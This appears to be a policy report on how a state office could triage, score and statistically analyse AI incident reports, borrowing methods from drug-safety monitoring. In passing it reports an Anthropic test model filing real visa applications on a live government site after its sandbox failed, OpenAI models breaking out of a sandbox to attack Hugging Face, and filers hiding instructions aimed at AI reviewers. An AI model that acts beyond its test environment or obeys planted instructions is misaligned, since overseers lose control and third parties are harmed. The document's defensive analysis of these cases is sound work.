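California has yet to settle much of this. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, treats triage as a design choice to make at the start, along with which companies the rules cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. Carnegie expects these choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Only a few frontier developers file reports, so the Office of Emergency Services can read every company report in full, and its main triage decision is whom to tell. The law lets it pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government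 and other state agencies, but it must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Agreeing in advance who receives which kind of report would avoid having to debate it during an emergency.

Escalation also achieves little if nobody then investigates. State AI laws require companies to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, but neither the EU nor the US states now require such investigations. A White House task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to flag incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

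### What should go into the score

For the remaining incidents, a score should estimate how much harm the office could prevent by acting. That depends on how severe the harm is, how many people are exposed, how reliable the report is, and whether action can still help. With $r$ as the chance that the report is accurate, $n$ the number of people still exposed, $s$ the average harm to each if nobody acts, and $h$ the share of that harm the office could prevent,

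$$\text{score} = r \times n \times s \times h$$

Urgency is how fast $h$ falls while the report waits. The table compares three invented reports, with harm counted in serious injuries. Its third column is $n \times s$.

| Report | Chance it is accurate | Injuries still to come | Preventable today | Preventable in a week | Score today | Score in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic tool contributed to a death, and the only hospital using it has switched it off | 95% | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
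| An app is giving 2,000 people wrong insulin doses | 80% | 20 | 90% | 40% | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| A fitness chatbot is giving 40,000 people risky advice | 80% | 40 | 50% | 50% | 16 | 16 |

The death is the most severe event so far, but $h$ depends on how much harm is still avoidable, and the office can no longer prevent the death. If analysts have time for only one review, they should choose the chatbot. If they can do both this week, they should start with the insulin app, because delaying that review by a week would mean eight more injuries, while nothing is lost by delaying the chatbot review.

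The office should still review every death in full, whatever its score. The hospital may be wrong that nobody else uses the tool, and the authorities may need to hold someone responsible.

An office can estimate $r$ from the share of a company's earlier reports that full reviews confirmed, and from whether an employee checked the evidence. But a company with a poor record will get fewer reviews, so it will have few chances to improve that record even if its reports get better. The office also should not use the record to decide whether someone is in immediate danger, since a careless company can still report a real emergency.

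Severity is the hardest input to measure. Any scale that covers deaths, lost privacy and damage to elections requires comparing very different harms. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale gives more weight to harms that are easy to count. They also note that existing scales don't adjust for who is affected, although a chatbot that encourages delusions is far more dangerous to a user with psychosis. The office could assign a higher severity level to incidents that affect children and other vulnerable people.

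Some incidents with almost no harm are worth a full review. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model under test that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. The score would be close to zero, even though the incident showed that the model would act on a live government system when its test environment failed. It would probably deserve an alert under the eighth of Gomez and colleagues' criteria. Analysts therefore need to be able to move a surprising incident up the list.

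### Comparing four ways to choose reports

Cebrian and colleagues simulated how an overloaded AI supervisor might choose among reports. They compared four policies:

- taking reports in order of arrival
- choosing at random
- taking the highest priority scores
- balancing priority with a variety of risk types

Reports came from community users, organised crowdsourcing projects and experts. Each report had a processing cost, a potential damage and an "accessibility" score from 0 to 1 for how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The researchers drew all three values from probability distributions that they set separately for each source.

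| Source | Reports per month | Average accessibility | Damage scale | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 25 | 0.71 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Crowdsourced | 12 | 0.50 | 200 | 7.4 |
| Expert | 5 | 0.29 | 500 | 20.1 |

The priority score for a report with accessibility $a$ and potential damage $d$ was

$$p = \log(1 + a\,d)$$

Each run lasted 15 months. In the first three months, the supervisor observed how much work arrived, and its capacity was then half that amount. The researchers ran each policy 100 times. The last column shows average damage divided by average cost, to compare what each policy achieves with the same budget.

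| Policy | Average damage per processed report | Average cost | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Choosing reports by priority instead of order of arrival tripled the average potential damage of those the supervisor processed. Each took more of the budget on average, so the supervisor could process fewer of them, but the priority policy still dealt with about 2.4 times as much potential damage for the same budget. Adding variety lowered the average damage per report by 18%, but lowered the damage dealt with for the same budget by only about 5%.

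The exact ratios matter little, because a few extreme cases dominate the averages. The most damaging 1% of reports under the priority policy scored above 6,200, eleven times the average.

### Did the simulation assume its main result?

Cebrian and colleagues warn that ranking by priority may neglect problems that ordinary users report. In their simulation, this results from the settings, which give an average expert report at least ten times the potential damage of an average community report but make the community report only about 2.5 times as accessible. Expert reports therefore tend to rank higher. If all three sources had the same distribution of damage, community reports would usually rank highest because they are the most accessible.

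The assumption is sometimes reasonable, since experts look for serious flaws and users often report annoyances. But it would be wrong for a parent reporting that a chatbot encouraged a child to attempt suicide. The simulation also fixes what each source can notice, so community users never report security problems and experts never report privacy problems. An office that gave experts extra points because of these results would be relying on an assumption the researchers never tested. The office should score the harm in the report and use the source only to judge how reliable the report is.

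The logarithm can also make the policy favor several small risks over a much larger one. This doesn't happen if analysts take the highest scores first, because the logarithm doesn't change the order. But the paper defines the priority policy as choosing the set of reports with the highest total score that fits the budget. At an accessibility of 0.5, a report with a damage of 100 scores 3.9 and one with a damage of 10,000 scores 8.5. Four of the small reports together score 15.7 and use less of the budget than one typical expert report, so the policy would choose them over a risk 25 times as large as all four combined. The reports chosen used a lot of the budget on average, which suggests that the program took the highest scores first and avoided this problem. An office that ranks reports under a budget should compare expected harm per hour of review, without the logarithm.

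The researchers also tried their method on WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. They treated the 152,296 conversations flagged as toxic as reports and used Detoxify, a program that scores offensive language, to fill in the missing values. Damage was 500 times the highest toxicity score, and cost depended on the sum of the scores. Accessibility rose with conversation length, up to ten turns.

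Ranking by priority put the high-damage conversations first, while order of arrival mixed them with the others. This result was inevitable because the same toxicity scores determined both the ranking and the damage. The test shows that the method can sort a large set of real conversations, but not that it finds the harmful ones. A politely worded request for help with a nerve agent could get a toxicity score near zero. The measure of accessibility is also doubtful, since a user who needs ten turns to get a harmful answer may have found the model harder to exploit than one who needs two.

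### What random checks cost and reveal

Analysts see only the incidents at the top of a ranking, so they may not notice when an incident is wrongly ranked low. The example office can look for these mistakes by reserving 215 of its 2,150 full reviews for incidents picked at random from those below the top.

The analysts would then review the top 1,935 reports by score and find 69 serious incidents instead of 71. The other 6,465 reports would contain 15 serious incidents, and a random sample of 215 would include one of them every two years on average. With the checks, the office would therefore find one or two fewer serious incidents a year.

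In return, the office gets evidence about incidents it would otherwise never review. Each incident in the sample represents about 30 that nobody reviewed. If the ranking works as intended, there is only a 9% chance that a year's sample will contain two or more serious incidents. If the ranking is no better than chance, the probability is 63%. Finding two in one year would therefore be a good reason to examine the scoring.

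The sample is too small to measure exactly how well the ranking works. Even if the ranking were useless, the sample would contain no serious incidents about 12% of the time, so a single year without any would be weak evidence that the ranking works. Several years of checks would give a better estimate, if the office does not keep changing how it scores reports.

### Language models as first-pass readers

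A language model could read every report within minutes of its arrival. One test of how well a model can rank cases comes from emergency medicine. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults in the Emergency Department* (Williams et al., 2024), GPT-4 read notes on 10,000 pairs of patients whom hospital staff had placed in different urgency categories, and it picked the more urgent patient in 89% of pairs. On 500 pairs that a doctor also judged, the model was right 88% of the time and the doctor 86%.

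If a model put the serious incident first in 89% of pairs, and the scores formed two bell curves as before, about 85% of serious incidents would land in the example office's top 2,150. The assumed ranking is therefore plausible. Incident reports may be harder to rank than patients, because a company may want its incident to look minor, while doctors have little reason to play down a patient's condition in clinical notes. On the other hand, current models are far more capable than GPT-4. An office can test a model's ranking by having it score old reports whose outcomes the office already knows.

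Replacing the human first pass altogether would free 2,100 hours, enough for 350 more full reviews. Those reviews would find only two or three more serious incidents, because they would cover cases below the cut-off. If the model's ranking caught even three percentage points fewer serious incidents than the analysts' ranking, the office would gain nothing. The office would do better to have both the model and an analyst rate each report, and to review any incident that either rates as serious.

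Many companies will use a language model to draft reports, and if that model overlooks a danger, a similar model ranking the reports at the office may overlook it too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

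Using a model from a different developer therefore helps only partly, though it keeps a company's model from judging reports about that company. The office should also give the model the original logs so that it does not depend on the filer's summary.

Companies may also learn how to influence the score. A company that wants to avoid attention could describe an injury as an "unexpected output", while a nervous one could mark everything as urgent. Some filers might hide instructions for the model in their reports. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden messages telling AI reviewers to praise them. Honest reports can also contain instructions that the model might follow. If an attacker hijacked an AI agent by planting instructions on a web page, a good report of the incident will quote them.

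To limit the damage a hidden instruction can do, the office can calculate a minimum score from the form's fixed fields and let the model raise that score but not lower it. The instruction could waste an analyst's time by raising a report's score, but it couldn't push a report that someone is in hospital below the minimum. A company could still enter false information in the fixed fields, but that would be a specific false statement to a regulator, which is easier to penalise than vague wording.

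### Common harms that never reach the top

Ranking incidents one at a time puts a small harm near the bottom, however often it happens. Gomez and colleagues' test cases include the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, thousands of users acting independently produced about 6,700 images an hour. A complaint about one image of an adult might never get a full review at the example office, but the case as a whole was one of the five cases that led to escalation.

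The office can reserve some reviews for categories that rarely reach the top of the ranking, as in the simulation's policy of balancing priority with variety. If it set aside 50 of its 1,935 ranked reviews, it would skip the 50 lowest-ranked reports it would otherwise have reviewed, which would contain fewer than one serious incident on average.

Ignoring reports may also lead people to send fewer of them. Cebrian and colleagues added a feedback loop to their model in which each source becomes more or less willing to report depending on how many of its reports the supervisor processes. Under priority-based policies, experts reported more while community users and crowdsourcing projects reported less. Problems with user experience and content moderation then returned. They built this response into the model, so it isn't evidence of how people behave, but it is plausible for members of the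 public, who have no duty to report. Companies that are legally required to report can't stop so easily. The office could encourage the public to keep reporting by acknowledging each complaint and publishing what it did about the most common ones.

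## Finding patterns across reports that prove little alone

An incident that ranks too low for a full review can still be useful if the office counts it. In a drug safety database, a single report of liver failure after a patient took a new medicine proves very little, because livers fail for many reasons. But if liver failure makes up 3% of the reports about that medicine and only 1% of the reports about all other medicines, the medicine may be harming people.

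A child exploitation tipline can't use weak reports in this way. Each CyberTipline report has to lead police to a particular child or suspect, and a thousand reports without a location won't give them an address. A drug safety report only has to add one to a count. Even if many reports are mistaken, comparing the counts for different medicines still works as long as mistakes are about as common for each.

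Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe how regulators go from counting to investigating:

1. Software checks every combination of a drug and a reaction, and flags those that people report more often than expected.
2. Staff check whether the reaction is already known, for example from the drug's label.
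3. A clinician reads the reports behind the flag, looks for other explanations and judges whether the cases resemble one another.
4. If the suspicion survives, the regulator assesses it further, often with other data such as health records.

### Three measures of unusual reporting

Suppose the example office's 8,400 distinct incidents include 1,000 about System A, and that in 30 of those 1,000 the system allegedly failed in a particular way, such as by deleting a user's files without permission.

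| | Alleging the failure | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $a = 30$ | $b = 970$ | 1,000 |
| All other systems | $c = 74$ | $d = 7{,}326$ | 7,400 |
| Total | 104 | 8,296 | 8,400 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the failure's share of System A's reports with its share of all other reports:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{0.03}{0.01} = 3.0$$

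The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{30/970}{74/7{,}326} \approx 3.06$$

The information component (IC) compares the actual number of reports with the number $E$ that the office would expect if System A had the same share of this failure as the whole database:

$$E = \frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{a+b+c+d} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 104}{8{,}400} \approx 12.4$$

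$$\text{IC} = \log_2 \frac{a + 0.5}{E + 0.5} \approx 1.24$$

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 2 means about four times as many. Cutroneo and colleagues give the formula without the two 0.5s, which would make the result 1.28. Adding them makes little difference here, but it prevents very high scores when the numbers are tiny. A single report where the office expected 0.01 would get an IC of 6.6 without the 0.5s and about 1.6 with them.

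One common rule flags a combination if it has at least three reports and the 95% confidence interval for the ROR lies entirely above 1. System A's interval runs from 1.99 to 4.70, so software would flag it. The choice among the three measures matters little. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, regulators can use whichever is easiest, but the threshold needs more thought because a lower one finds problems earlier but also gives staff more flags to investigate.

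A PRR of 3.0 means that this failure makes up three times as large a share of System A's reports as of the other systems' reports, not that System A fails three times as often. Suppose people used System A 30 million times that year and the other systems combined 37 million times. System A would have one report of the failure per million uses, and the others would have two. System A's PRR is high only because it has few reports of anything else. The table also can't show whether the 30 allegations are true.

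### How well the method finds known risks

In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested these methods on 399 drug-reaction pairs. Earlier researchers had classified 165 as real side effects and 234 as false. Khouri and colleagues looked for each pair in VigiBase, which then held more than 21 million reports. The table shows the results of their standard ROR analysis.

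| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real side effects | 106 | 59 |
| False pairs | 17 | 217 |

The method caught 64% of the real side effects and wrongly flagged 7% of the false pairs. It clearly succeeded with propylthiouracil, a thyroid drug that can severely damage the liver. In American reports, even the lower end of the drug's confidence interval was 57.6.

Real side effects made up 41% of the test pairs, but they would be much rarer in everyday screening. Suppose the example office checks 100 AI systems for 30 types of failure each, and 30 of the 3,000 combinations are real faults. At the same error rates, the office would flag about 19 of the real faults and 216 combinations with no fault, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

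Investigating the flags is still a good use of time. If each flag took as long to investigate as a full review, the office would have to skip 235 reviews near the bottom of its ranking, where fewer than 1 incident in 100 is serious. It would miss about two serious incidents but find 19 recurring faults. This calculation assumes that AI failures are as easy to detect as drug reactions, which nobody has tested.

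European drug regulators also review many potential signals for each one they confirm. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the EU's database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, and the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. The EU's drug safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year. Member states had validated 27 of them and the agency had validated 33, roughly one for every 36 potential signals it reviewed.

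*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed 603 potential signals that the US FDA published between 2008 and 2019. The FDA had resolved 68.5% of them by the end of 2021, and 78% of the resolved signals led to regulatory action (HealthDay News, 2022). This is a much higher success rate, but the FDA had already chosen which signals to publish. *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* (Schneider, 2022) reports that published studies supported only about a third of the actions. The FDA may have had evidence that it did not make public, or it may have acted on weak evidence.

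Results also depend on analysts' choices. Khouri and colleagues ran seven versions of the analysis, for example counting only serious cases or only reports from health professionals. About 60% of the pairs came out positive in some versions and negative in others. But the typical real side effect was positive in five of the seven versions, while the typical false pair was positive in none. An office should therefore choose several versions in advance, so that nobody can pick the one with the most striking result, and give priority to patterns that appear in most of them.

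### A false alarm

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million American reports for drugs associated with osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue that has lost its blood supply. They excluded cases in the jaw, which have different causes. Steroids called glucocorticoids stood out in the American reports and again in Canadian and Japanese data.

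Qi and colleagues also found a statistical association between osteonecrosis and voxelotor, a treatment for sickle cell disease, which itself causes osteonecrosis. When they compared voxelotor only with other drugs for the same disease, its ROR was 0.97, so the original association was probably a false alarm.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A chatbot that people use for emotional support will have more reports about suicide than a coding assistant, even if it responds well. The office should compare it with other chatbots that people use for the same purpose.

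Investigators have to follow up these patterns, but researchers outside the regulators often don't do so. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) traced 56 suspected new side effects that researchers had published after this kind of analysis. It found no study confirming any of them. A later study of one, miscarriage after antiviral drugs, found no association.

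### How publicity, duplicates and large filers distort the count

The ratio can change a great deal even if System A's behaviour doesn't. Each row of this table makes one change to the worked example.

| Change | System A | Other systems | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 1,000 | 74 of 7,400 | 3.0 |
| A news story prompts 30 more reports of the failure | 60 of 1,030 | 74 of 7,400 | 5.8 |
| The office misses 20 duplicates | 50 of 1,020 | 74 of 7,400 | 4.9 |
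| System A's developer files 1,000 trivial reports about other things | 30 of 2,000 | 74 of 7,400 | 1.5 |
| Another company files 300 more reports of the same failure | 30 of 1,000 | 374 of 7,700 | 0.6 |

A company can therefore weaken the evidence against its own product by reporting defensively. If a flag requires a PRR of at least 2, the 1,000 trivial reports would remove it.

Publicity strongly affected reports about tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that had been the subject of mass litigation. In the American data, its reporting odds ratio (ROR) for osteonecrosis was 157.9, but Qi and colleagues found that lawyers had filed 84.5% of the cases. Among reports from health professionals, the ROR was 6.33, close to the 6.24 in Canada. Litigation had inflated the American figure about 25-fold, but there may still be a real risk, so ignoring the drug would also have been a mistake.

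Removing lawyers' reports only partly solves the problem, because some reports that law firms solicit arrive through patients or manufacturers. Most publicity has a smaller effect than law firms' solicitation. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies found that publicity matters less for detecting signals than researchers once believed.

In the last row of the table, another company's reports make System A's failure look normal, an effect called masking. Qi and colleagues measured masking with 34 common drugs that have no plausible connection to osteonecrosis. The median ROR for these drugs was 0.16, as if they protected against osteonecrosis, because a few other drugs had so many reports of it. Removing those few drugs from the data multiplied the remaining estimates by about 2.35.

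Serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported reactions, according to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*. An AI office is more exposed to masking because one filer may dominate its reports, as Meta did at the CyberTipline. The office can check for masking by repeating the analysis with one large filer left out at a time and seeing which new flags appear.

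Duplicates can also create a pattern where none exists. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's incident monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

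### The missing denominator

If reports about a system double, the system may be failing more often, or twice as many people may be using it. A rate of harm is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of that denominator the field's most important unsolved measurement problem.

For self-driving cars, miles driven are a natural denominator. For hiring software, Santoro would want the number of decisions it influences, which employers don't have to disclose. Hospitals have several possible denominators, which give very different rates. Suppose AI systems contribute to harm in 10 of 1,000 hospital stays, and each stay involves 300 AI outputs and five decisions in which a doctor responds to one of those outputs.

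| Denominator | Total | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 300,000 | 0.003% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Hospital stays | 1,000 | 1% |

AI-assisted decisions are probably the best choice, because hospitals could count them if their records marked when a doctor had used AI. But every company has to use the same one, whichever one a regulator chooses.

In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed ways to handle the problem. Mengesha and colleagues list four problems with raw counts of AI incidents and a response to each.

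| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Analysts define the same kind of incident differently | Specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period |
| A count can't separate a more harmful system from a more widely used one | Estimate harm and use separately |
| Analysts treat missing data as a lack of harm | State how good the evidence is, and decline to answer if it is too weak |
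| Totals depend on who reports and how often | Compare trends, which are more reliable if the bias stays the same |

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to American users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that newer models gave far fewer undesired replies to such users. Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with estimates of how many Americans used any chatbot.

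| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, rather than sixfold as the database alone would suggest, while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues class this as "mitigating", though their simulation of the uncertainty gave that label a probability of only 58.6%.

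The estimates of harmful conversations are probably much too high. OpenAI had measured its models' replies in deliberately challenging conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied the results to ordinary ones. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, behaved like ChatGPT. The downward trend is more credible than the totals, since the same bias affects both years. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the data were too poor to identify any trend.

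*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested press-based incident counts against better data. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision and the miles they drive. Monthly collisions since 2019 had a correlation of only 0.12 with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

They also used statistical rules to assign each month to one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents through rapid growth to a rare and controlled problem. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The press data revealed almost nothing about the trend in collisions, although some disagreement is natural because journalists cover dramatic crashes and the state also counts minor ones.

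Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of press-reported incidents stayed flat. The rate per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.274).

Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars" given to deepfake software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After adjusting 296 incidents for stars and media attention, they found that risk had risen in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. But a star only shows that someone bookmarked the software, and one person can use it to make thousands of deepfakes.

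Abraham and colleagues conclude that expert panels should decide which phase a harm has reached, using the statistics as one source of evidence. Public health agencies work similarly. The paper offers little evidence that panels would judge correctly, because the researchers made the expert judgement on self-driving cars themselves and already had the official data.

### What carries over to AI

The formulas work as well for AI systems as for drugs, but a drug stays the same for decades, while an AI company may change its model within weeks and keep the product's name. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of undesired replies from ChatGPT's default model fell from about 60% to 20% in August 2025 and to 8% in October, so the yearly average of 33% is not close to the rate for any of these versions.

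Suppose 100 of System A's 1,000 reports concern a version released in October, and those 100 include 24 of the 30 alleged failures.

| | Alleging the failure | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| System A, all versions | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0 |
| October version | 24 of 100 | 24.9 |
| All earlier versions | 6 of 900 | 0.5 |

Version numbers let the office tell the company which update to investigate. If reports omit them, the office has a moderate pattern and may order the company to fix a fault that a later update has already removed.

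Splitting reports by version also leaves fewer in each group. If System A's reports arrived evenly over the year, the office would have five reports of the failure after two months, and the lower end of the ROR's confidence interval would be about 1.1, barely enough for a flag. If the company replaced the model every month, the faulty version would be gone before the office had enough reports to flag it. Combining versions of the same model gives larger groups, but only makes sense if the update didn't affect the behaviour in question.

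Statistical pattern-finding is of little use to the American state offices that supervise frontier developers, because one analyst can read everything those few companies send and will notice if three reports describe the same problem. It would be more useful for complaints from the public and for reports on the EU's high-risk systems. But EU reports go to separate national authorities, so 30 reports of one failure could arrive as three in each of ten countries. The Commission, which those authorities must notify, could combine the reports, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that no law requires anyone to do so.

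AI also lacks a standard list of failures. Even the medical vocabulary that drug regulators share has no separate term for osteonecrosis of the hip, so Qi and colleagues had to remove 9,804 probable jaw cases from their initial 33,964 reports. An AI category such as "harmful advice" would similarly mix different problems.

An office that wants to find patterns needs at least the following data.

| Data | What it allows the office to do |
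|---|---|
| Exact model version and the date it went into use | Connect a failure to an update |
| Narrow type of failure, from a shared list | Count similar incidents together |
| What the person was using the system for | Compare systems with the same use |
| Date of the incident as well as the report | See whether reports followed a news story |
| Who reported it, and whether a lawsuit or publicity prompted them | Test whether the pattern survives without those reports |
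| Incident number | Count each incident once |
| Monthly use of each version, by country and purpose | Calculate a rate |

The first notice already covers the version and most of the dates, and companies could send usage figures separately, perhaps every three months. A company that considers its exact figures a trade secret could give a range, such as 2 to 4 million conversations, which is precise enough to reveal a tenfold difference in failure rates between systems.

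### Whether this justifies collecting more reports

Drug regulators have often acted on reports that proved little individually. *A stratification method based on clustering* cites a study of 228 FDA drug safety warnings and says the FDA's report database was the first source for 87 of them (38%). According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, about two-thirds of the agency's major safety actions in 2009 relied on individual case reports. Supporters of broad AI reporting can reasonably argue that a narrow trigger would exclude weak reports that together reveal a pattern.

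More reports don't always make patterns easier to find, though. If everyone reported twice as many incidents of every kind, System A's ROR would stay at 3.06 and the lower end of its interval would rise only from 1.99 to 2.26. The gain would be larger after two months, when the lower end would rise from about 1.1 to 1.5, which could reveal a dangerous fault sooner. But if the additional reports were mostly defensive filings about trivial events, they could hide the pattern. Loke and colleagues warn that broad reporting can swamp a drug database with irrelevant reports, and *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* gives growing volume as one reason flags become less precise as a drug ages.

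The example office would also complete a quarter fewer full reviews if its intake doubled. If companies took an hour to prepare each of the 12,000 extra reports, they would spend another 12,000 hours on reporting.

AI companies can also supply better data than drug companies can. A drug manufacturer can't watch patients at home, so it depends on someone noticing and reporting a reaction, and most reactions go unreported. An AI company often has logs of how people use its system. It can check a random sample for a particular failure and report both the number of failures and the number of conversations it checked. Mengesha and colleagues learned far more about self-harm conversations from OpenAI's two published figures than from the 14 entries in the AI Incident Database. They recommend surveys and company data for harms that are very common or too private for people to report.

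Finding patterns is therefore a good reason to collect more data, but a weak reason to require more individual reports. For minor failures, companies could send summary reports like those the FDA accepts for medical devices, along with usage figures for each version and the results of random checks. The office's software could then look for patterns without an initial review of every event.

Developers have no logs for systems that run on customers' own computers, and their checks will miss harms they haven't thought to look for. The office should therefore keep accepting individual reports from users and the public, and use software to count the minor ones.

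## Checking whether the system works and correcting it

In the worked example, the office's ranking leads analysts to 71 of the 84 serious incidents that companies report. A real office would know about the 71 because its analysts reviewed them, but it would have to estimate the total. It would know even less about serious incidents that nobody reported.

An office can track five measures using its own records and a yearly survey of filers. All of them can mislead.

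| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first pass | Hours from a report's arrival until an analyst reads it | An average hides a few urgent reports that waited for weeks, and leaves out any still waiting |
| Share leading to action | Reports after which the office issued a warning, ordered a fix or referred the case, divided by all reports | The result depends on what counts as an action and which reports go into the total |
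| Precision by filer | Share of one company's reports that prove to be serious | Most companies file too few reports for a meaningful figure |
| Serious incidents found late | Those the office learned of after the deadline, or from someone other than the filer | The number rises when people start looking harder |
| Filer hours per useful report | Hours companies spend on all their reports, divided by the number that led to action | It improves if companies fill in the form carelessly |

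Suppose the example office acts only on the 71 serious incidents it finds. The share leading to action is then 3.3% if measured against the incidents it reviewed in full, 0.8% against all distinct incidents, or 0.6% against all reports. The office should choose one of these measures in advance and keep to it.

Precision by filer is a useful measure only for large filers. The example office's 600 companies each average fewer than four full reviews a year, and a typical company reports a serious incident about once every seven years, so its precision would be zero in most years, however careful it was. For small filers, the office should instead measure whether reports are complete and accurate.

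The 2026 break-ins show why late discoveries are hard to interpret. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. That delay was a failure of detection. But Anthropic then reviewed its old tests and found three more incidents, which would also count as late. A regulator should want companies to do such reviews, so the office should count incidents found this way separately.

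If each report takes a company an hour, the companies that report to the example office spend 12,000 hours a year on reports, or 169 hours for each serious incident the office finds. This excludes the time they spend on monitoring and on deciding not to file.

Measuring delay can also have side effects if delay leads to lawsuits. Techdirt's *Our Online Child Abuse Reporting System Is Overwhelmed* quotes a case from the 2024 Stanford study in which six months passed between a task force receiving a CyberTipline report and police arresting the abused children's foster parent. The resulting lawsuit settled for $10.5 million. Some local police forces have since left the task forces or refused to join, which may be partly because they fear similar lawsuits. If the slowest force stops accepting reports, the average delay may fall without making children any safer.

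### How often authorities use reports elsewhere

The older systems have figures on use, but they count different things.

| Reports | Estimate of use | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline, United States | 5% to 7.6% | Reports that led to an arrest |
| Currency transaction reports filed 2014–2023 | About 5.4% | Reports that police or other investigators opened through FinCEN's portal in those years |
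| The same reports, in 2023 alone | Under 3% | Reports they opened through the portal or their own systems |
| Suspicious activity reports, 2017 | 4% (median bank) | Reports that prompted an inquiry to the bank |

The arrest estimates come from the Stanford study, so they predate the sharp rise in enticement and trafficking reports in 2025.

Banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious. The figures on their use come from *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress. Institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in the ten years, and investigators opened roughly 9 million of them through the portal.

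Nobody has an equally good figure for suspicious activity reports. The 4% comes from a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wants lighter reporting duties. A bank hears from investigators only if they need more information, so the survey missed reports that investigators read without contacting the bank.

Bank reports look much more useful when we count how many investigations have one on file. In fiscal 2025, nearly 80% of investigations by the criminal arm of the US tax authority had a suspicious activity report on the main subject, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. Nearly 67% had a currency transaction report. But only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires both kinds of report. A person under investigation for tax crimes may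 well have moved large sums of cash, so having a report on file doesn't show that it helped the investigation.

### Why a low rate of use does not prove waste

Storing an unread report costs little, and one useful report can be worth thousands of others. Under the earlier threshold rule, an office with unlimited staff should read any report with a better than 1 in 1,600 chance of being serious. That office could be right to collect reports even if 99.9% of them proved useless.

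The share of reports that have been accessed also grows over time. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* gives access rates within three, five and nine years of filing, and a report filed in 2023 had little time to be accessed before the study ended. GAO looked only at law enforcement, so its figures leave out use by intelligence agencies.

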